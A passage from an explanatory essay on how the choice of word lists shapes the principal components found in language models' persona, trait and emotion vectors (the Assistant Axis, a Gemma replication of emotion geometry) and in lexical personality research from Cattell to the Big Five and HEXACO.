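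Lu and colleagues compute the Assistant Axis, the direction they use in their steering experiments, by subtracting the average of all the fully role-playing vectors from the average default activation. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this difference of means and the first principal component was above 0.71 in every model, which still allows an angle of nearly 45 degrees between them. They recommend the difference of means to anyone who repeats the work, because the first component might not point towards the assistant in every model. This is sensible, but it means deciding in advance that the assistant matters, and the PCA result was interesting because nobody had specified the default character beforehand.

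### The same analysis with 240 traits

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a list of 240 traits, also drafted with Claude Sonnet 4. This time they used Chen and colleagues' method, with five pairs of opposite instructions per trait. Four components were enough to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, while Llama required seven, compared with 19 for the roles.

In all three models, "conscientious" was among the five most extreme traits at one end of the first component. Those five also included "methodical" and "calm" in Gemma and Qwen, and "diplomatic" and "supportive" in Llama. Traits such as "mercurial", "edgy", "flippant" and "bitter" were at the other end. Lu and colleagues named this component regulated to reactive in Gemma and Qwen, and agreeable to antagonistic in Llama. They interpreted the second as analytical to intuitive in Qwen and Llama, and as understated to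 expansive in Gemma. The third went from accessible to erudite in Qwen and Llama, and from flexible to imposing in Gemma. Overall, the components correlated more strongly across models for traits than for roles, with no correlation below 0.70 for any of the first three.

Companies presumably want their assistants to be calm and conscientious, not bitter, so Lu and colleagues take the first trait component as further evidence that models distinguish personas by how assistant-like they are. The trait analysis also partly addresses the concern about roles that entered the analysis twice, because each trait produced only one vector. But the link between the first role component and the first trait component depends largely on how one interprets the trait words. The calm end of Qwen's trait component also includes "solemn" and "serious", and the reactive end of Gemma's includes "whimsical" and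 "goofy", so "seriousness" would fit these lists about as well as "similarity to an assistant".

### 171 emotions

In April 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues, mostly researchers at Anthropic, published a study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that used short stories instead of role-play. They didn't release their code or stories, and outsiders can't record Claude's activations. Hollowell therefore rebuilt the pipeline on the base version of Gemma 2 27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026). Hollowell kept every choice the original study disclosed, including the list of 171 emotion words, and set explicit rules for the steps it left vague.

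Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 stories in total. The topics included two coworkers stuck in an elevator and a neighbour who wants to install a fence. Since every emotion has stories on every topic, differences between topics should largely cancel out. The instructions banned the name of the emotion and its direct synonyms, so a story about a frightened person had to convey fear through behaviour, physical sensations, dialogue and setting. Hollowell checked 300 stories by hand and found that 298 clearly depicted the right emotion.

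Gemma processed stories that Claude had written, whereas in the role study each model produced its own responses. Hollowell therefore limits the claim to how Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction.

For each story, Hollowell averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be established. Hollowell then averaged the results over each emotion's 1,200 stories and subtracted the average of all 171 emotions, which gave one vector of 4,608 numbers per emotion.

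These vectors could still contain differences unrelated to emotion, and the pipeline has a step to remove some of them. Claude wrote 500 deliberately unemotional dialogues between a person and an AI assistant. Hollowell ran PCA on Gemma's activations for the dialogues and took enough of the leading components to explain half of their variance. If $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are these components, each with length 1, then the cleaned version of an emotion vector $v$ is

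$$v' = v - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (v \cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

Each term in the sum is the part of $v$ that lies along one of the neutral components. In the earlier two-number example, the calmness vector was (4, −3). If activations on neutral text varied mainly in the second number, the neutral component would be (0, 1). The part of the calmness vector along it would be (0, −3), and subtracting that would leave (4, 0). In Gemma, this step removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors.

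This step assumes that whatever varies in unemotional text isn't emotion. That can't be strictly true, since a direction that separates brisk from leisurely prose in neutral text might also help separate panic from serenity. Here the step made little difference to the main results.

The first component in Gemma runs from "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened" to "optimistic", "kind" and "cheerful". The second runs from "nostalgic", "serene" and "depressed" to "playful", "outraged" and "indignant". These look like valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is), the two dimensions that psychologists have long used to arrange emotion words in a circle.

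Following the original study, Hollowell could check these names against human judgements. In 1977 the psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published 300 people's ratings of 151 emotion terms, and 45 of those terms are among the 171.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (original study) | Gemma 2 27B (replication) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the first component | About 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance along the second component | About 14% | 13.4% |
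| Correlation of the first component with valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second component with arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Each component was nearly uncorrelated with the other rating (−0.13 and −0.02), so neither component is a blend of valence and arousal. With only 45 words, the estimates are rough. The 95% intervals are 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, and each contains the original figure. Without the cleaning step, the correlations in Gemma were 0.68 and 0.62.

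Comparing a component with human ratings is a much better way to name it than reading a few extreme items. Still, a correlation of 0.72 means the ratings account for only about half of the variation in where the 45 words fall. Hollowell counts valence as replicated but not arousal, which appears as a separate second component only with the full list and in the later layers.

The variance shares also depend on the layer. Sofroniew and colleagues used one about two-thirds of the way through Claude, so Hollowell used layer 31 of Gemma's 46. The close match with Claude was found at this relative depth. At layer 10, the first component accounted for 43% of the variance instead of 26.7%. The choice of layer hardly matters in the later part of the model, since the pattern of similarities between emotions is almost identical from layer 27 to layer 34.

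The choice of stories also affects the results. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applies PCA to emotion vectors from other open models and compares the components with a different set of human ratings. Hollowell reports that the study's correlation with arousal peaked at 0.17 to 0.21 with one collection of stories and 0.41 to 0.45 with another.

### Who chose the items

Critics can check Allport and Odbert's selection of words against the dictionary it came from, but a list that researchers brainstorm with a model has no defined pool to check against. Lu and colleagues chose their 275 roles from characters that Claude Sonnet 4 suggested. Nobody knows how many roles a language model can play, so nobody can say what share of them the list covers, whether it has too many supernatural characters and too few ordinary occupations, or how to draw a second sample from the same population.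 Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the instructions for each role, so when Gemma, Qwen and Llama played a bohemian, all three followed Claude's description of one, which would tend to make their vectors more similar.

Brainstorming is useful because there is no dictionary of characters, and the nearest equivalent, a list of occupations, has no ghosts or hives. A model trained on an enormous amount of text can also suggest a wide range of characters in minutes. Researchers could make the method easier to check by publishing the exact prompts and every rejected suggestion, or by asking several models for lists and comparing the resulting axes.

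Researchers studying traits can start from a defined pool of words. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) starts from 2,818 trait adjectives and groups them by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to pieces of text. The groups were organised around a negative dimension and didn't resemble the Big Five. The researchers suspect that basic features of the words produced these groups. The result shows that starting from a large pool of words doesn't guarantee familiar axes. We can't infer from it what Lu and colleagues would have found with the same adjectives, because they extracted activations during role-play.

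The 171 emotion words come from ordinary English. They include clear emotions such as "angry" and "sad", but also words that a personality psychologist would count as traits, such as "stubborn", "greedy" and "patient". They also include near-synonyms that Cattell would have merged, such as "afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified". In Gemma, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987.

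The list also contains more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones. Hollowell noticed that 93 of the 171 words fell on the negative half of the first component and asked whether the model or the list was responsible. Human valence ratings were available for 161 of the words. Based on those ratings alone, 101 of the 161 should have fallen on the negative side, but only 88 did. Hollowell concludes that the negative tilt comes from the list. The replication kept the original words, so it shows only that two very different models organise this list similarly.

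Zeng and colleagues chose their 53 traits by written rules. Each of their four domains had to mix desirable and undesirable behaviour, every trait needed a basis in published research, and the traits within a domain had to be conceptually distinct. The list has 17 traits for clinicians, 19 general ones, eight for elementary school teaching and nine for AI agents carrying out tasks. These rules let a reader dispute a particular choice, even though the pool of candidate traits is still vague. Zeng and colleagues wanted to know which traits models show by default and which ones steering can bring out, so they didn't need a representative sample. If someone ran PCA on their vectors, almost a third of the data would be about clinical manner.

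Their general traits include all of the Big Five by name. *PERSONA* (2026) goes further and uses ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five dimension. That list is reasonable for controlling a model's personality but, like Norman's 20 scales, would be poor for discovering how many dimensions the personality has.

The list of concepts can also come from a crowd. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) cut 499 crowd-sourced trait scales to 385. Their published criteria excluded scales about occupation, demographics and physical appearance, much as Norman and Goldberg had excluded social roles and physical terms from their dictionary-based lists.

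## Why the list decides the leading components

PCA counts every item on a list as a separate data point, even when several items mean almost the same thing. A researcher who adds more words of one kind therefore gives that kind more influence over the components. This follows from the formula for the covariance matrix. For $n$ items with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and average $\bar v$, it is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i-\bar v)(v_i-\bar v)^{\mathsf T}$$

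Each term in the sum is a table of products for one item, and $S$ is the average of these tables. Suppose the list contains several kinds of item, and every item comes with its opposite, so that the average vector is zero. Items of kind $k$ lie along a direction $u_k$ of length 1, have vectors of length $\ell_k$, and make up a share $p_k$ of the list. Then

$$S = \sum_k p_k\,\ell_k^2\,u_k u_k^{\mathsf T}$$

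The directions and lengths come from the model and the prompts, but the shares come from whoever wrote the list.

For example, suppose a model represents warmth along one direction in a plane and cheerfulness along another, 60 degrees away. The list has warmth words with their opposites (kind and cruel) and cheerfulness words with theirs (sunny and gloomy), and all the vectors have length 1. With equal numbers of each,

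$$S = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.433\\0.433&0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.625&0.217\\0.217&0.375\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component lies halfway between the two directions, 30 degrees from each, and accounts for 75% of the variance. A researcher might call it pleasantness. If nine-tenths of the items are warmth words instead, the first component lies about 3 degrees from warmth and accounts for about 93% of the variance, and the same researcher would probably call it warmth. The model is the same in both cases, with its two directions 60 degrees apart.

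| Share of warmth words | Angle between first component and warmth | Variance along first component |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57° | 93% |
| 25% | 50° | 83% |
| 50% | 30° | 75% |
| 75% | 10° | 83% |
| 90% | 3° | 93% |

The first component explains more of the variance as the list becomes more lopsided. So when a few components explain most of the variance, as they do for Lu and colleagues' traits, the reason could be that the model organises traits simply or that the list is narrow.

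Length matters even more than number, because the formula squares it. If the two kinds are equally common, making the warmth vectors three times as long has the same effect as including nine times as many warmth words. Hollowell found that emotion vectors in Gemma differ in length, and that longer ones tend to lie further toward the pleasant side of the first component, with a correlation of 0.41. The shortest vectors include "troubled", "upset" and "bitter", while "playful", "kind" and "hysterical" have some of the longest. Hollowell doesn't interpret length as a measure of how important or intense an emotion is, so words with long vectors may get extra weight for no good reason. Researchers can prevent this by rescaling every vector to length 1, but that also gives full weight to short vectors that may be mostly noise.

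Psychologists usually give every adjective the same variance, so the remaining concern is how many words each group contains. In factor analysis, the loadings have to reproduce the correlations between words, and a group of $m$ words supplies $m(m-1)/2$ of these. Cattell's 48 words around "talkative" would have supplied 1,128 correlations, and his six around "clever" only 15. In *Principles of Exploratory Factor Analysis*, Goldberg and Velicer (2006) advise researchers to base the selection of variables on theory or earlier findings. This is sensible, but it means new lists tend to keep the proportions of old ones.

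### Near-synonyms

Cattell used the term "bloated specific" for a factor that appears because a list has many versions of one narrow item. In the factor model, a word's error term includes anything distinctive about its meaning. If the list also has a near-synonym, the two words share that distinctive part, and with enough near-synonyms the shared part becomes a factor.

Suppose ten general neuroticism scales each load 0.6 on a neuroticism factor, so that they correlate with each other at 0.36. Some further scales, which measure a weak sense of self, load 0.6 on the same factor and 0.6 on a second factor that only they share, so they correlate with each other at 0.72. With two of these self scales in the analysis, the second principal component has a variance of 0.94, less than that of a single scale. With 15 of them, its variance is 2.1, and most researchers would take it seriously as a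 separate dimension.

Much the same happens with real data. Earlier factor analyses had suggested that problems with the sense of self fall outside the Big Five. *Self-pathology, the five-factor model, and bloated specific factors* (2016) tested this in three studies totalling 1,553 participants, using 15 scales of such problems and two measures of the Big Five. The problems formed a factor separate from neuroticism when the researchers included all 15 scales, but loaded on neuroticism when they included only some of them. The result held in two independent samples and with both measures. Scales of social withdrawal and sociability behaved the same way, but scales of anxiousness only partly replicated the result, so adding scales doesn't always produce a separate factor.

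*Maladaptive Variants of Adaptive Traits and Bloated Specific Factors* (2018) reports 25 more sets of analyses in which the researchers deliberately included too many items from one narrow trait. In 23 of them, those items separated from the broader dimension they had belonged to. The study recommends balanced collections of scales, which is good advice but hard to follow in exploratory research. To balance a list, researchers need to know what kinds of item there are, which is what they hope to learn from the analysis.

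The usual checks on quality don't help much either. Psychologists often judge a scale by its internal consistency, which is high when its items correlate strongly with one another. Boyle (1991) points out in *Does item homogeneity indicate internal consistency or item redundancy in psychometric scales?* that a high value may just mean that the scale asks the same question in several ways.

The emotion list has more near-synonyms for some feelings than for others. Hollowell sorted the 171 emotions into ten groups by the similarity of their vectors. The group for low mood contained 32 emotions and the group for fear 29, while the group for compassionate warmth contained only eight. Many words near the edges of groups moved when the algorithm started from a different random point, but the core of the fear group was stable. In a search of ordinary documents, the vectors for "frightened" and "scared"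 shared 19 of their 20 highest-activating passages, so for practical purposes they measure the same thing. The number of fear words may partly explain why fear marks the unpleasant end of Gemma's first component, but results from one list aren't enough to establish this.

Whether to merge near-synonyms depends on what researchers want to study. If they want axes that reflect English vocabulary, the 29 words are part of what they are studying. But the number of English words for fear shouldn't affect the result if they want to know how a model organises emotion.

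### Missing and scarce content

Any component with a variance above zero is a weighted sum of the centred item vectors. If $w$ is a component and $\lambda$ its variance, then $Sw = \lambda w$, and so

$$w = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((v_i-\bar v)\cdot w\big)(v_i-\bar v)$$

A direction at right angles to every centred item can't appear in any component, however much the model uses it. Gemma's 171 emotion vectors have 4,608 coordinates each, but after subtracting their average, they span at most 170 dimensions. Their variance is exactly zero along the other 4,438 or more.

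Content that is scarce on the list is nearly as hard to find as content that is missing from it. On a list of 275 roles with vectors of equal length, a quality that only one role has contributes at most about 0.4% of the variance. Factor analysis has the same limitation. Goldberg and Velicer say that identifying a factor requires at least three variables, and they recommend at least six. If a list had only one or two words about a sixth dimension of personality, those words would therefore look like error.

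### Components with nearly equal variance

Suppose a list has 100 pairs of opposite emotions with vectors of equal length. In 51 pairs the two words differ only in valence, in 49 they differ only in arousal, and the model represents valence and arousal at right angles. The first component is then valence. Replacing two of the valence pairs with arousal pairs makes arousal the first component. Replacing them instead with two pairs like "excited" and "depressed", whose words differ equally in both, makes the first component an equal blend of valence and arousal. In all three cases the first component carries 51% of the variance and the second carries 49%, so a researcher couldn't detect the change from the percentages.

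A theorem by Chandler Davis and William Kahan limits how far a component can turn. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, put it in a convenient form:

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\,\lVert \hat S - S\rVert_{\text{op}}}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\ \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}$$

Here $S$ and $\hat S$ are the covariance matrices from the old and new lists, and $\theta$ is the angle between component $j$ before and after the change. The top of the fraction is twice the largest change in variance along any single direction. The bottom is the gap between the component's variance and that of its nearest neighbour in the ranking. A component can turn a long way if this change is large compared with the gap. The gaps come from the old list alone, so researchers can see which components are fragile before they try another list.

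In the warmth example, increasing the share of warmth words from 50% to 55% changes the variance along some direction by 0.043, and the gap is 0.5. The bound therefore limits the turn to about 10 degrees, and the actual turn is 4.9 degrees. If the right-hand side reaches 1, the bound allows any angle, but the component may not turn at all.

In Gemma, the first three components of the emotion vectors carry 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. If a new word list changes the share of variance along any direction by at most 0.9 percentage points, the first component can turn by at most about 8 degrees. The second has no such limit, because it is only 1.8 points ahead of the third and the change could close that gap. This may help explain why the valence axis is more stable than the arousal axis, which no longer matches the second component in most of Hollowell's analyses of shorter emotion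 lists.

Yu and colleagues also give a version of the bound for a group of components, which depends only on the gaps between the group and the components outside it. The second and third components can therefore mix with each other while the plane they span barely moves. Hollowell's results are consistent with this. At layer 31, human arousal ratings correlate at 0.67 with the second component and at 0.75 with the best combination of the second and third. At layer 26, the figures are 0.41 and 0.71. The best combination can never do worse than one component alone, but the increase at layer 26 is large, and most of the arousal there lies along the third component. When two components are this close, reporting the plane is safer than naming each axis.

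### Centring and keying

Centring subtracts the average vector before PCA and so removes whatever all the items have in common. For scales with two poles, the result depends on which pole the researcher puts first, a choice known as keying.

Suppose the scale from cold to warm has the vector (3, 1) and the scale from cruel to kind has the vector (3, −1). The large first number represents something they share, perhaps how pleasant a person is. As written, both scales run from unpleasant to pleasant. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes the shared direction, and the only component left is the difference between warmth and kindness.

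Reversing the second scale, so that it runs from kind to cruel, changes its vector to (−3, 1). The average is now (0, 1), and subtracting it leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The only component is now the shared direction, because subtracting the average has removed the difference between warmth and kindness. Reversing the scale doesn't change what kindness means, but the two analyses produce axes at right angles.

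This matters much less with hundreds of scales in mixed order. In Geng and colleagues' set of 385 two-pole scales, each vector points from the first pole listed to the second. The average of all the vectors is only 6.8% as long as a typical one, so centring removes little. Geng and colleagues write that reversing a scale changes the sign of its loading but not the underlying geometry. This is strictly true only without centring, but the difference is tiny when the average is so short. If they had always put the desirable pole second, the average would probably have been much longer, and centring would have removed part of the difference between good and bad traits.

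Psychologists do something equivalent when they rescale each person's ratings to average zero, as Goldberg did. This works as intended on a list that balances desirable and undesirable words, but on a list of only desirable words it would also remove most of the difference between people rated well overall and people rated badly.

Roles and emotions usually enter the analysis without opposites, so centring removes what the items have in common. For the 171 emotions, that is whatever distinguishes an average emotional story from a neutral one. The average also depends on the mix of items, as does the variance. A contrast between two clusters adds most to the variance when the list has equal numbers of both. If a share $p$ of the roles are occupations, the rest are fantastical characters, and the centres of the two groups are a distance $d$ apart, the contrast contributes $p(1-p)d^2$. This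 is $0.25d^2$ for an even split but only $0.09d^2$ when nine-tenths of the roles are occupations.

### What stays the same

Changing how many items of each kind are on the list doesn't change the space they span, as long as at least one item remains for each direction. In the warmth example, the items span the whole plane whether warmth words make up 10% of the list or 90%. But researchers usually keep only the few leading components, and the proportions help decide which directions rank high enough to be kept.

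The distance between two items also stays the same, even after centring, which subtracts the same average from both. But centring can change their cosine similarity. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a similarity of 0.8 before centring and −1 afterwards, although the distance between them is 2 both times.

Researchers can therefore compare two systems item by item without choosing any axes. Geng and colleagues calculated how similar each pair of traits was in the model Qwen 2.5-7B and how strongly the same pair correlated in people's ratings of fictional characters. Across all 73,920 pairs, the two measures correlated at 0.765. This correlation still depends on the list, because a model could score well just by recognising synonyms. Geng and colleagues therefore removed the pairs where both traits belonged to the same cluster of near-synonyms, about a fifth of the total, and the correlation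 fell only to 0.708. Subtracting the average vector changed the 0.765 figure by less than 0.001.

Researchers who do want axes can deliberately vary how much each kind of word counts, for instance by averaging each group of near-synonyms into one item and rerunning the PCA. Goldberg and Velicer recommend analysing the same data in several ways and think that a researcher whose conclusions hold up "may be on to something". An axis that still appears after such changes doesn't depend much on how many words of each kind the list contains, although it can still depend on what the list leaves out.

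### Sampling error and selection

Sampling error is the random variation that comes from using a limited number of people, stories or items. More data of the same kind reduces it. Goldberg and Velicer report that when a factor's main variables have loadings averaging 0.6, the loadings differ from their true values by about 0.10 on average in a sample of 100 people, and by about 0.03 in a sample of 1,000.

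A selection effect comes from the rule for choosing items, so more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Suppose a researcher draws pairs of words at random from a pool in which 90% are warmth words and 10% are cheerfulness words. With 20 pairs, the share of warmth words will typically be between 83% and 97%, and the first component will lie between about 1 and 5.5 degrees from warmth. With 2,000 pairs, the range shrinks to between 2.7 and 3.1 degrees. The larger list makes the estimate more precise, but the component still reflects the pool's 90% share of warmth words. With an equally large list from a balanced pool, the component would lie 30 degrees from warmth.

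The ordinary measures of uncertainty leave out this second problem. To calculate the intervals for the correlations with human ratings, Hollowell repeatedly resampled the 45 emotions that had ratings, not the full list of 171 that determined the components. Even resampling all 171 would mostly show how much the result varies among lists with the same proportions of fear, joy and low mood. Writing another thousand stories for each emotion would make the vectors more precise but add no new emotions. To measure a selection effect, researchers have to choose the items by a different rule and see whether the axes change.

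## What happened when personality researchers changed the word list

Four of the studies that established the five factors, published between 1949 and 1981, used variables from Cattell's list of 35 or revisions of them. Fiske, Tupes and Christal, and Norman analysed ratings of new groups of people, and John Digman and a colleague reanalysed six earlier studies. All four found five factors, but any bias in Cattell's list would have affected every study in the same way.

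Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, measured this bias by comparing Cattell's list with one designed to represent common trait adjectives. Peabody (1987), in *Selecting Representative Trait Adjectives*, had sorted 571 terms into categories by meaning and chosen 57 scales to represent them, such as warm–cold and thorough–careless. Cattell's list is about 60% as long, so if it were representative, it would have about 60% as many scales of each kind.

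| Kind of scale | In the list of 57 | Expected in a list of 35 | In Cattell's 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and impulse control | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Intellect | 10 | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Emotional stability | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Culture | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Cattell had too many scales for emotional stability partly because he added terms from technical psychology, such as "neurotic" and "hypochondriacal". The sizes of the factors changed when the scales changed. In Tupes and Christal's eight data sets, conscientiousness accounted for an average of 8% of the variance and emotional stability for 12%. When Peabody and Goldberg asked 126 students at Swarthmore College to rate one person they liked and one they didn't, using the 57 scales, conscientiousness accounted for 14% and emotional stability for 4%. In Goldberg's similar ratings of liked, neutral and disliked people on another set of adjectives,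 the figures were 13% and 4%.

All of these analyses still produced some version of the five factors. Cattell's choices seem to have affected the sizes of the factors, and the content of the fifth, more than the number of factors.

Norman's 20 scales, which later researchers often reused, caused a different problem. Norman kept the scales that belonged most clearly to one factor and dropped those that fell between two. For example, he kept versions of "sociable" and "talkative" as markers of extraversion, but not versions of "warm" and "flexible", which fell between extraversion and agreeableness. Peabody and Goldberg point out that with slightly rotated axes, "warm" and "flexible" would have been clear markers of agreeableness, and the same rule would have excluded "sociable" and "talkative". Either choice leaves clusters of scales with nothing in between, so every later analysis of the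 same scales puts the axes in the same place.

### Goldberg's broader lists

Goldberg's answer, published in 1990, was to repeat the analysis with far more words. He took 1,431 adjectives that Norman had sorted into 75 categories, and treated each category as one scale in the self-ratings of 187 students. He also sorted 479 more common adjectives into 133 groups of near-synonyms and analysed four samples:

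- 314 self-descriptions
- 187 self-descriptions
- 298 descriptions of people the raters liked
- 194 descriptions of people the raters liked, disliked or felt neutral about

He found versions of the same five factors every time.

Goldberg also varied the mathematics. He applied five methods of factor extraction, the step that turns a table of correlations into an initial set of factors, to the 75 categories. He rotated each result in two ways, one that keeps the factors uncorrelated and one that lets them correlate. Factor scores from the two rotations correlated at 0.99 or higher on average for each extraction method, and scores from the five extraction methods had average correlations between 0.95 and 0.996 for each rotation. Peabody and Goldberg report that no such technical choice ever had as large an effect as the choice of words or of the people rated.

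The choice of people to rate mattered most for agreeableness. This factor accounted for 13% of the variance in the Swarthmore students' ratings of people they liked and 11% in their ratings of people they didn't like, but 23% when Peabody and Goldberg pooled the two. Agreeableness will therefore look smaller in a study where people describe only themselves and their friends, even if the words are the same.

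Goldberg's analyses are strong evidence that the five factors don't depend on Cattell's particular variables. They are much weaker evidence that the factors don't depend on the rules for excluding words, because nearly all of his adjectives came from Norman's category of stable traits. He included a few words for moods and attitudes, such as "anxious" and "jealous", but left out most of the evaluative words.

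Researchers continued to disagree about the content of the fifth factor, a disagreement Goldberg called "somewhat of a scientific embarrassment". Peabody and Goldberg trace it to the mix of words about intelligence on each list. Some, such as "intelligent" and "perceptive", describe controlled thinking, and others, such as "curious" and "imaginative", describe a more expressive kind. In 14 of 16 relevant analyses, both kinds loaded mainly on the same factor, which was easy to interpret as intellect. If a list has mostly expressive words, as Costa and McCrae's did, the factor can look like openness to experience. If it has almost none of either kind, as in the Air Force data, the factor looks like culture.

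### Putting the evaluative words back

In 1987 the psychologists Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller included the words that everyone since Allport and Odbert had excluded. They divided an abridged American dictionary into about 60 sections, picked seven or eight pages at random from each, and took the first adjective on each page that could complete "tends to be ___" or "is often ___". This gave 400 terms, including moods and evaluations such as "awful" and "excellent". Many were unfamiliar, so the questionnaire also included phrases from their dictionary definitions, and 585 university students used it to describe themselves.

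Tellegen and Waller tried solutions with 5 to 20 factors and preferred the one with seven, which became known as the Big Seven. Five of its factors were close to the Big Five, although conventionality took the place of openness. The two new factors were Positive Valence, which included words like "important" and "outstanding", and Negative Valence, which included words like "evil" and "vicious".

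Waller and Verónica Benet studied Spanish, and Waller, Tellegen and Moshe Almagor studied Hebrew. Both studies aimed to take one term from every fourth page of a dictionary and reported seven factors. Saucier (1997), in *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, finds the agreement weaker than the matching number of factors suggests. Four of the Spanish factors correlated at 0.60 to 0.79 with their counterparts on a Big Seven questionnaire, but Negative Valence reached only 0.47, and the other two matched worse. In Hebrew, none of the seven factors drew even half of its words from a single Big Seven category, and no conventionality factor appeared.

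Saucier suspects that sampling pages was partly to blame. Words that describe people aren't spread evenly through a dictionary. In the edition Tellegen and Waller used, pages of words beginning with "self-", "un-", "well-" and some other prefixes had at least three times as many familiar ones as an even spread would predict. If a researcher takes one word from each selected page, those words will be underrepresented, and obscure ones like "rhadamanthine" can get in because no other word on their page describes people. Differences between the English, Spanish and Hebrew results could therefore come from the word samples as easily as from the cultures.

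### Four lists for the same people

Saucier wanted to test the exclusion rules. He started from more than 3,300 adjectives and asked students, and later other city residents, how often people use each one to describe someone. He kept the 500 most familiar but replaced 14, such as "dead" and "pregnant", that don't suit an ordinary rating task. Fifteen graduate students then sorted the words into categories. A majority classed 89 as dispositions, 85 as temporary states, 183 as social evaluations and 38 as descriptions of physical appearance. There was no majority for the other 105.

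More than a third of the most familiar words were therefore of a kind that most earlier studies had excluded. Excluding them fits poorly with the lexical hypothesis, in which frequent use is a sign of importance. Researchers who drop these words are relying on their own definition of personality rather than on the vocabulary.

Saucier collected 700 adults' descriptions of themselves and 201 students' descriptions of acquaintances, and analysed both sets using four different word lists. Because each analysis used the same people and ratings, any difference in the results had to come from the choice of words.

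He judged each solution by its stability, which he measured in two ways. One was to split the words into random halves and correlate the factor scores from each half. The other was to compare the loadings in the two samples using Tucker's congruence coefficient. If word $i$ has loading $a_i$ on a factor in one sample and $b_i$ in the other, the coefficient is

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

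This is the cosine similarity between the two sets of loadings, so a value of 1 means the loadings have the same pattern. The table gives the average of the two measures.

| Words analysed | 3 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors | 7 factors | 8 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 dispositions and states | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 252 dispositions, broadly defined | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
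| 455 words, without physical terms | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| All 500 words | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Saucier concludes that five factors suit the narrower lists and seven suit the wider ones. The results fit this pattern, but some of the differences are very small. With the 252 broad dispositions, for example, five factors scored only 0.01 higher than six. The evidence for three factors is stronger. They were at least fairly stable with every list, and the average correlation between matching factors from different lists was 0.95 or higher. These three are broad versions of extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and they include much of the content of the other two factors in the five-factor model.

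With all 500 words, the first five of the seven factors were still recognisably the Big Five. The sixth, attractiveness, included "beautiful" and "sexy", but also social evaluations such as "delightful" and "terrific". The seventh consisted mostly of insults, including "evil", "good-for-nothing", "corrupt" and "stupid".

No separate Positive Valence factor appeared, even though the list included 14 words that earlier studies had linked to it. In the self-descriptions, nine of these words, such as "outstanding", grouped with intellect, and the other five, such as "impressive", grouped with attractiveness. The earlier studies may therefore have found a Positive Valence factor because their lists had too few words for intellect and attractiveness to show that it was a mixture of the two.

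The insult factor might be partly a statistical effect. "Homeless" and "blind" also loaded on it, and they have little in common with "evil" except that hardly anyone describes themselves with any of these words. Words that almost everyone rates at the bottom of the scale have similarly lopsided distributions, which can make them correlate. The 20 adjectives with the most lopsided self-ratings all loaded on this factor at 0.30 or higher. The factor also disappeared from the self-descriptions when Saucier did not rescale each person's answers, although it remained in the descriptions of acquaintances.

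The four lists overlap heavily, which makes the agreement between them less impressive. For instance, the 455 nonphysical words are the full list with 45 words removed. A harder test is to analyse only words that researchers usually leave out. In *The Structure of Social Effects*, Saucier (2010) did this with words for a person's effect on others, such as "charming" and "annoying". Peer ratings gave two factors, which he interprets as how much pleasure and how much pain someone causes others. Even the three large factors did not appear in their usual form.

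### Honesty as a sixth factor

Other researchers found a sixth factor without including evaluative words. In 1994 Zsófia Szirmák and Boele De Raad couldn't find the Big Five in a five-factor analysis of Hungarian adjectives, and their results pointed to six factors instead. Italian and French studies later found six similar factors. In 2004 Ashton, Lee and colleagues compared eight studies in seven languages (Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish) and found roughly the same six factors in each. Their model is called HEXACO, for Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness.

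Saucier (2009), in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, counts how many of the eight studies placed each word on each factor. "Honest" marked the honesty factor in six studies, "sincere" and "hypocritical" in five, and "greedy" in four. Two other factors also changed. Bad temper, which the Big Five partly assigns to neuroticism, became the low end of agreeableness. Emotionality kept anxiety but gained sentimentality, with courage at its opposite end.

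Earlier word lists may help explain why English-speaking researchers had missed an honesty factor. Peabody and Goldberg's 57 scales included only three about honesty, morality and fairness, the minimum for identifying a factor. In ratings of real people, those three loaded on agreeableness and conscientiousness instead. Cattell's list of 35 had only one clear counterpart to them. The number of factors extracted matters too. Saucier notes that many data sets that had supported the Big Five yield the six-factor alternative if the researcher extracts one more factor.

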